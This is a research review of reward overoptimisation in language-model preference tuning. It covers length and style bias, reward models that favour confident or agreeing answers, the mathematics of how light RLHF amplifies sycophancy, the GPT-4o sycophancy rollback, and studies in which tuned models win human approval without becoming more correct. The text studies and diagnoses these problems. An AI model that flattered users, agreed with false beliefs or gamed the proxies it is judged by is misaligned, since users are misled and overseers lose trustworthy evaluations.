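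The researchers also tested two variants. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. They first fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation data, then applied all three methods to 92,000 TL;DR comparisons, using seven values of β. As the gold measure, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones.

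The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries rose with KL and then fell, as gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well.

The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with a weak KL penalty did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. That took about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150. A weak penalty lets the model move far in few updates, so this early peak may not have been at low KL. A caption in the appendix instead links the early decline in the smaller models to low KL budgets, without explaining the difference. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, but it also reached much higher KL at the same β. The largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

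A model trained with DPO can overoptimise even without a separate reward model to exploit because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, comparisons constrain only the relative probabilities of the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and labellers preferred the first to the second once and the second to the first once. The DPO loss is the same whether the model gives each of those two responses half the time or almost always gives the third, which nobody has judged.

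### Small budgets and simple features

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much tuning depended on length by sampling summaries from each tuned model and fitting a straight line to predict log(π/π_ref) from the number of tokens. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was higher for the smallest model than for the larger ones. At every size, it was also higher when the KL budget was small.

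They suggest that a model with few parameters, or little freedom to change, relies more on simple features. Wang and colleagues make the related argument in their survey that optimisation favours superficial features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. This is some of the most direct evidence for the pessimistic view of light tuning, since it concerns what changes when the model stays close to its reference.

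The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the researchers offer their explanation as a hypothesis and the measurements come from a single summarisation dataset. Some of the correlation would also appear even if tuning never favoured length. The log ratio of a summary is a sum over its tokens, and the terms are positive on average for text sampled from the tuned model, so longer summaries tend to have higher totals. This effect grows with KL, so it could help explain the high R² of the smallest model, which moved furthest, but it can't explain why R² was higher at small budgets.

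In theory, the KL budget shouldn't affect how much of the log ratio is explained by length. If DPO reached its exact solution for a fixed reward, the log ratio for each prompt would be r/β plus a constant, so changing β would only rescale it. The observed difference presumably arises because real training doesn't reach that solution, or because different values of β lead to different implicit rewards. Either explanation is compatible with models learning simple features first, but the result may not carry over to best-of-n or to reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model.

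R² also measures a share of the change, which can be large even when the change is tiny. In an invented example, length explains half of the variation in the log ratio at 0.02 nats and a fifth at 2 nats. If length and the log ratio are normally distributed, the average length rises by 0.14 standard deviations at 0.02 nats and by 0.9 at 2 nats. Length explains a larger share of the change in the lightly tuned model, but that model's summaries are barely longer than before.

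The researchers then added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model to try to remove the incentive to write more. Win rates still rose and then fell, so the model was not exploiting length alone. The researchers suspect that the correction may even have made overoptimisation worse.

At low KL, the corrected model won less often than the ordinary one, although it did better once the researchers adjusted the win rates for length. This is consistent with longer summaries accounting for some of the early gain in GPT-4's judgement. It doesn't show whether those summaries won because of padding or because they covered the post better.

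### Reward gains at equal length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the contribution of length in ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model. They used PPO to tune 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, which uses upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, which has conversations with artificially generated preferences.

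They sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after tuning within each bin. The weighted average of those differences is the gain at equal length. They attributed the rest of the gain to the shift towards longer responses. The table gives the share attributed to length for a standard KL penalty and for one three times as high.

| Preferences | Average length before and after standard tuning (tokens) | Share of reward gain due to length, standard penalty | Share due to length, high penalty |
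|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 85% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 44% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 81% |

The runs with a high KL penalty are the closest to light tuning. On WebGPT, the stronger penalty cut the reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20 and held the average length to 120 tokens, but length still explained 85% of the smaller gain. That estimate is more trustworthy than the 98% for the standard run, where responses before and after tuning overlapped so little in length that few could be compared. On Stack, length did not explain most of the gain, perhaps because responses were already close to the length limit.

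These are shares of the gain in proxy reward, so they don't directly show how much of a gold gain is cosmetic.

The WebGPT data suggest that the reward model mostly learned to favour longer answers, although the raters preferred them only slightly. The raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most comparisons, and that its confident predictions mostly followed length, whether right or wrong. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

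### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length and gave the highest reward at a chosen target length. They also drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. The gold measure was a simulated panel of 12 annotators built from OpenAI's language models. The table shows how often the panel preferred each result to the starting model's responses.

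| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward contained no information about whether an answer was right, but it produced nearly the same gains as the learned reward model. An early rise in gold reward is therefore poor evidence that the proxy measures quality.

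Length alone didn't determine the panel's preferences, however. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and did no better than the starting model. PPO with the length reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56% of the time. Without a KL penalty, it produced longer answers that won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model has to be more descriptive to reach the target length.

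Choosing the longest of eight responses is the clearest low-KL test in the study, since it moves at most 1.2 nats from the reference model. It gave a significant improvement on Stack but not on the other two datasets. Selecting for a surface feature can therefore produce an early gain on the gold measure, but whether it does depends on the task.

One sample answer became correct but also padded after tuning with the learned reward model. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before tuning. After tuning, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then continued for a long paragraph about glass, paper, salt and sand.

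Tuning doesn't have to make responses longer. After the researchers balanced the Stack data for length, the tuned model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before tuning. The panel preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. A reward model trained for harmlessness tended to favour shorter responses, and tuning against it didn't increase length, though the outputs eventually looked strange. The very high figures for WebGPT are probably largely due to noisy preferences and a weak reward model. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation work, length explained about a third of the gain over the reference model.

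### Learning a style by imitation

People can also mistake style for substance when nobody has optimised a reward. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used supervised tuning on examples to train language models to copy ChatGPT's answers. Their results are relevant to the demonstration stage that comes before reward optimisation, but they don't belong on a curve of proxy reward against KL because no reward was optimised.

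The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. More imitation data brought little further improvement in these ratings.

Factual accuracy didn't improve with the ratings. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after broad imitation training, and the smaller Llama model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation didn't improve the general knowledge or coding scores either.

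Training a model to imitate ChatGPT changed its style quickly. GPT-4 judged 57% of the untuned model's answers to have an authoritative tone, and 99% after training on 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in that comparison. When ChatGPT used a list, the untuned model also used one 13% of the time, which rose to 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A reference model trained this way would already have much of this style at zero KL. In one example, both ChatGPT and the imitation model answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong.

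The ratings partly reflected a real improvement for users, since the imitation models stayed on task while the untuned models often failed to follow instructions. Training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers also raised the larger model's Natural Questions score from 20 to 27, so supervised tuning can improve more than style if the examples contain the right content. But crowdworkers without expertise often missed factual errors, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as theirs, so using both as gold measures would have given a false sense of confirmation.

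### What newer reward models favour

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, with uneven results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four newer ones near the top of a public leaderboard. They used school mathematics problems, each with three prepared answers: one short and correct, one wrong, and one correct but padded to about 477 words.

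The older model did no better than chance at choosing the short correct answer over the wrong one, but it often chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage verbosity and seem to have overcorrected.

The bias towards confidence was more consistent. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models gave a wrong answer a higher score without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer included the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training with a reward model that penalises hedging could make a language model sound more certain without making it more accurate.

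*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in language research, cites earlier evidence that human raters and reward models both favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

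Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for the same tendency inside two tuned models. They used preference data to train a small adapter that could strengthen or weaken interpretable features in an otherwise fixed model, then switched off groups of those adjustments. Switching off the style and formatting adjustments undid 58% of the improvement in the training objective for the 2-billion-parameter model and 21% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Switching off the adjustments to features related to honesty, safety and ethics undid 1% and 6%.

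This suggests that style was easier to learn from the preferences than honesty, especially for the smaller model. But the tuning was heavy enough that the larger model's score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, so these proportions may not apply to a model that has changed only a little.

A reward model can also prefer longer answers without much effect on its accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that all five reward models in its detailed analysis preferred the longer option on a test of utilitarian judgements. Estimating their accuracy for options of equal length changed it by no more than 0.03.

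The correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt is the most useful measurement for light optimisation. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on general instructions and found an average absolute correlation of about 0.10, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. By the small-change formula, optimising the reward to a KL divergence of 0.02 nats would change the average length by 0.14 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.72, and by 0.02 standard deviations if it is 0.10.

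Fein and colleagues also removed the length signal from the reward models' internal activations and used the modified models to choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, which corresponds to a KL of about 3.2 nats. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had reduced these models' accuracy on mathematics very little at this level of selection. The result is weaker evidence about essays or advice, where no answer key exists.

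### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Penalising length can push a model towards a different surface feature, so a gain that remains under the penalty may still not be real. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted points for each token it wrote. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

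| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended factual test | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made answers shorter, so a check of length alone would have suggested that it worked, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and already tends to get lower scores from reward models.

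The runs without a penalty are more reassuring. Confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, even though the reward model was one of the five that scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones. So a bias that shows up in prepared pairs of answers doesn't necessarily change the tuned model. The prepared answers differed only in the hedge, whereas responses produced during training differ in many other ways that may affect the reward more.

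Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference tuning. They found too little reported evidence to show that any of the methods had removed a bias without strengthening another. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with users in the tuned model's own responses.

### When extra length is useful

A longer answer may be better because it contains more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* by having GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers against its ordinary ones.

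Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects GPT-4's judgement mainly through the amount of information an answer contains. Repeating the same answer three times made it lose more often than it won, and adding broad, unrelated detail also lowered its win rate substantially. Asking GPT-4 to cover all the relevant aspects raised the win rate, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate.

They then compared models from the Tülu 2 family before and after DPO, using reference answers about as long as the models' own. DPO still improved the models, but by less than in the ordinary comparison, so length accounted for only part of the gain.

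However, their measure of information is based on entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is, and a false detail can be as unpredictable as a true one. It would count all the distances to Seattle's airport in Coste and colleagues' sample answers as information, even though most of them are wrong. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 can recognise obvious padding, but weaker evidence that longer answers win because they are more accurate or useful.

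A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers, but gave no new facts about the questions, raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. Some of that gain may be real, since a knowledgeable person who explains more is often more helpful. Still, a judged score can rise this much when only the manner of answering changes, and light tuning could presumably have the same effect.

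As with the Reddit summaries, adjusting for length can remove real improvement and leave in gains from tone. Suppose tuning raises a model's score by 10 points, made up as follows (the figures are invented):

| Source of the gain | Points | Real improvement? | Remains after adjusting for length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful facts that need extra words | 3 | Yes | No |
| Padding | 2 | No | No |
| Better content in the same space | 3 | Yes | Yes |
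| More confident tone | 2 | No | Yes |

The length-adjusted gain is 5 points, while the real improvement is 6. If the extra facts had been worth 1 point and the padding 4, the adjusted gain would still be 5, but the real improvement would be 4. So a length-adjusted gain can be lower or higher than the real improvement. The 85% for WebGPT is an estimate of how much of the reward gain came with longer answers, and some of those answers, like the one about the magnet, were better.

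Human choices could help to separate the cases. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that picks the longer answer in these pairs makes an error that the human judges didn't. Pairs in which people and the reward model both chose the longer answer are harder to interpret, because someone still has to check whether the extra sentences are true.

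## Sycophancy: what a slight push towards the reward amplifies

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should disagree. Like padding, it can raise a response's score without improving the response, but it does more harm because it can leave someone more confident in a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that even the slightest push towards the reward during tuning makes agreement more common if the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones. The same push makes agreement rarer if the reward model scores agreeing responses lower, as it did for most prompts in their experiments.

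### Why a favoured behaviour grows from the first step

The proof uses the same exact solution that DPO relies on. Shapira and colleagues write β for the strength of the push towards the reward, which is 1 divided by the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β here means more tuning instead of less. The tuned model is then

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one.

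Let g(y) be any number that describes a response, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. After tuning,

average of g = (average of g·e^(βr)) / (average of e^(βr))

where both averages on the right are over the reference model's responses. When β is small, e^(βr) is about 1 + βr. The top is then about (average of g) + β × (average of g·r), and the bottom is about 1 + β × (average of r). Dividing one by the other and dropping the terms in β² gives

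change in g ≈ β × [average of g·r − (average of g) × (average of r)]

The expression in brackets is the covariance of g and r, which is positive when responses with a high g tend to get high scores. So a weak push changes any behaviour by β times its covariance with the reward under the reference model. Bai and colleagues used the same small-change argument for reward. The KL divergence is about ½β² times the variance of the reward.

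For a yes-or-no behaviour that appears in a share p of responses, the covariance simplifies to

p × (1 − p) × (average score with the behaviour − average score without it)

Suppose 30% of the reference model's responses agree with a false belief, agreement scores 0.5 points higher on average, and β is 0.2. The rate of agreement then rises by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.021, or about 2 percentage points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. The labellers' bias needn't be large either, since under the Bradley–Terry formula a half-point difference means that they choose agreement 62% of the time.

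The next table extends the example to stronger pushes, assuming that the scores of agreeing and correcting responses are normally distributed with the same spread. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of e^(0.5β).

| β | KL in nats | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 54% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 76% |

The first half-nat adds 11 points, while the last six nats add 22, so agreement grows fastest per nat at the start.

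The factor p × (1 − p) makes the effect tiny when the reference model is sure of its answer. If the model agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same push adds 0.1 percentage points. Light tuning can do the most harm on questions where the reference model sometimes corrects the user and sometimes doesn't.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule, in which a power of the response's proxy rank replaces e^(βr).

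Agreement can rise at first and then fall as the push towards the reward gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues describe a case like this one. Agreeing responses always score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. Corrections average 0.05, so slight tuning makes agreement more common. Strong tuning favours the few excellent corrections so heavily that, once β passes about 1, agreement falls below its starting level. A developer who tested only the heavily tuned model would see an improvement and miss the early rise.

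### When part of the gain is polish

An invented example shows how the rule applies to a mixture of real and cosmetic gains. Each response has a substance score S and a polish score C, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 across the reference model's responses. A response's true value is S, but its proxy reward is S + 0.5C.

The covariance with the proxy is 1 for substance and 0.5 for polish, so a push of strength β raises S by β and C by 0.5β. The variance of the proxy is 1.25, which makes KL equal to 0.625β². (With normal distributions these results are exact for any β, not only for small ones.)

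| KL in nats | β | Rise in substance | Rise in polish | Rise in proxy reward | Share of proxy gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 20% |

A fifth of the proxy gain comes from polish at every KL, so stopping early reduces the gain from polish but not its share of the total. As with regressional Goodhart, true value never falls, and it rises 89% as much as it would under a perfect proxy at the same KL.

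The measured gap between the proxy and gold scores depends on how much weight the gold measure gives to polish. At 0.1 nats, the proxy score rises by 0.5. A gold measure that scores only substance rises by 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.1. One that gives polish half as much weight as the proxy does rises by 0.45, leaving a gap of 0.05. If the gold measure gives polish the same weight as the proxy does, it also rises by 0.5, and there is no gap at any KL.

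Sycophancy is worse than polish because it lowers a response's value, while polish leaves it unchanged. If each point of C also lowered true value by one point, the true gain at 0.1 nats would be 0.2, but a gold measure with the proxy's bias would still show 0.5.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Whether light tuning makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on the sign of the covariance, which researchers can estimate without tuning the model. Shapira and colleagues did this by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

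They generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. When the prompt asked whether muscle can turn into fat, for instance, the agreeing response told the user "you're basically right", and the correcting one explained that it can't. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

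The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of selection. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-n to responses from a different language model that had not been instructed to agree or to correct. As n grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence for the rule, because the tilt and the change in behaviour were measured on different models' responses.

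The 30–40% figure is a less certain estimate of what happens in ordinary tuning. The instructions changed the responses' style as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher for their encouraging tone, and they didn't control for length either. Without such instructions, a reference model's agreeing and correcting responses might differ less in tone. Agreement also wasn't always a mistake. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

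Most prompts tilted towards correction, and on those a light push makes the model more truthful. Overall sycophancy could therefore fall even while it rises on a third of the prompts. Whether it does depends on the size of the tilts and how unsure the reference model is, as well as how many prompts tilt each way. Shapira and colleagues found that a model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the one it started from, but they tested a fully tuned model, not one at low KL.

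Newer reward models have the same weakness. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and checked which response each of five reward models preferred. When the suggestion was wrong, all five preferred the response that agreed with it more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't remove this bias without also making the reward models less likely to prefer the user's answer when it was right.

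### Where the tilt comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's tilt towards agreement to the people who label comparisons. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when labellers choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, and light tuning would make agreement a little less common.

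They also conjecture that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged responses to their own messages, as do people who press the thumbs-up button in a chatbot.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 of those crowdworkers' comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

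However, with the other features held equal, no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24 points, half the gap in the worked example, so the same push would add only about 1 point of agreement.

More recent work also found a weak preference for agreement that varies between groups of raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's claims in three public datasets. In Bai and colleagues' data, raters preferred the response that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The remaining pairs were tied on agreement. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models,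 and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Bai and colleagues' data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Human raters are least reliable on questions they can't easily check. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated different replies to a user who believed each one. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained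 corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers should have been better judges than the users, because the mistaken beliefs were not their own.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of an AI judge that followed a written constitution. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discouraged it.

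### What happens during training

Light selection can reduce sycophancy even with a flawed reward model. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and used Claude 2's reward model to select among them. Selecting from 32 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. The selected responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

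The selected responses would have been more truthful still with a better reward model. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the reward model scored, it consistently selected less sycophantic responses. In a harder test, they instructed the language model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 responses for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses that the ordinary reward model selected were sycophantic, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. So even when selection improves on the reference model, the reward model's bias can leave responses much more sycophantic than they could have been.

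Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to praise a text because the user liked it as Anthropic tuned it against this reward model with reinforcement learning. The same reward model thus reduced one kind of sycophancy under best-of-n but increased it under reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the covariance rule, because the starting models and prompts were different, but Sharma and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

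Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the growth from an earlier stage. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. An AI judge gave the reward, following scoring instructions that either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. The researchers then measured how often each model endorsed claims it should have challenged.

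After 10 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values did this 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This is consistent with a behaviour that grows steadily from the start, though 0.34 points is hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, some of the differences were negative.

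A reward can encourage sycophancy even when it doesn't favour agreement itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also contained someone's suggested answer, which was right in a fixed share of cases. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. It didn't do so when they were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance level with four options).

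In the first case, following the suggestion was a good way to get the right answer, so it covaried positively with a reward that contained no mistakes. A model could learn the same habit from preference data if users are usually right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out. Accuracy on similar prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because following the suggestion raises accuracy there too.

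Soubki and colleagues also tested the rule step by step. They note that it has the same form as the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average value to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. The sum of the covariances over 100 training steps matched the final change in how strongly wrong suggestions swayed the model to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that it always follows them. These calculations used each updated model's actual probabilities, so they explain the change only after the fact.

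In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forecast changes in formatting and length, though not in sycophancy. They edited a reward model to give more or less credit for headers, lists and similar features. Before each run, they calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, using only responses from the current model. Across the six edits they analysed, the forecasts gave a consistent direction for 20 formatting changes, and all 20 were right. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in headers, lists and length after 200 steps.

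The same method predicted which edits would widen or narrow the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted ranking of the six edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking, but by step 200 the actual order had largely reversed. The early gap is therefore predictable from the reference model's responses, but it can be a poor guide to the later gap. The gold reward came from two other reward models, which may share some of the proxy's biases.

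They also found that the weight of the KL penalty hardly affected how quickly formatting changed at first, though a heavier penalty limited how far it eventually changed. These runs started from models already tuned for 600 steps. The penalty should resist the first small steps away from zero KL even less, because KL is flat there.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Much of a finished model's sycophancy may already be present in the reference model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at each stage of training. Their three benchmarks test whether models give up correct answers under pressure, echo users' opinions and protect users' self-image.

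After training on demonstrations, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points, because several scores fell. The developers used DPO and a related method instead of reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the results don't directly test Shapira and colleagues' theory. But they do count against the idea that preference tuning generally makes models much more sycophantic.

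The results are less reassuring about learning from demonstrations. Scores on the self-image benchmark rose from 41–53% for the pretrained models to 75–84% after the demonstration stage, but all three models also became less likely to give up a correct answer. A curve that measures KL from the end of that stage leaves out both changes.

Researchers disagree about how sycophantic pretrained models are. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an early study that found sycophancy in these models and a later one that failed to reproduce the finding with OpenAI's models.

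### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

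The covariance rule shows how this could happen, because the covariances of separate rewards add together. As an invented example, suppose agreement has a covariance of −3 with the main reward and +2 with each of two new ones. Adding either new reward alone leaves a total of −1, so tuning still discourages agreement. Adding both makes the total +1, and agreement grows from the first step. OpenAI hasn't published an analysis of this kind.

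OpenAI's routine checks did not reveal the problem. Scores on its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in such trials, so it was partly testing the model against the same user preferences that the new reward had encouraged it to satisfy.

Some expert testers, who were a more independent check, noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests.

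OpenAI hasn't said how far the update moved the model in KL, so the episode isn't evidence that the problem began at low KL. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle, but a change can seem subtle to its developers and still involve a lot of tuning.

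## Human approval against correct answers

On tasks with known answers, researchers can check whether answers that win more human approval are also more often correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that after tuning, people approved of a model's answers more often although the answers were hardly more correct. A later re-examination found that the training set-up had left out most of the text needed to answer the reading questions. With the full text, correctness rose along with the reward. Neither study reports KL, so best-of-n experiments give better evidence about light optimisation. In those experiments, correctness on mathematics problems usually rises at first and then levels off or falls slightly, but on some programming problems it falls as soon as selection begins.

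### Training reward, approval and truth

Wen and colleagues separately measured the training reward (the proxy), human approval (how often people with limited time judge an output correct), and whether the output is actually correct. Most of the experiments on summaries and chat measured only the first two, or used a reward model in place of human approval. The difference between approval and correctness is similar to the one davidad drew between a quick click and a research group's considered verdict.

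The reading questions came from QuALITY, a benchmark of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The reference model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Wen and colleagues tuned it with PPO in two separate runs, one against a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, the other against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons.

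The programming problems came from APPS, where a correct program has to pass an average of 34 tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 for any other. This crude rule correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with human judgements at only 0.49.

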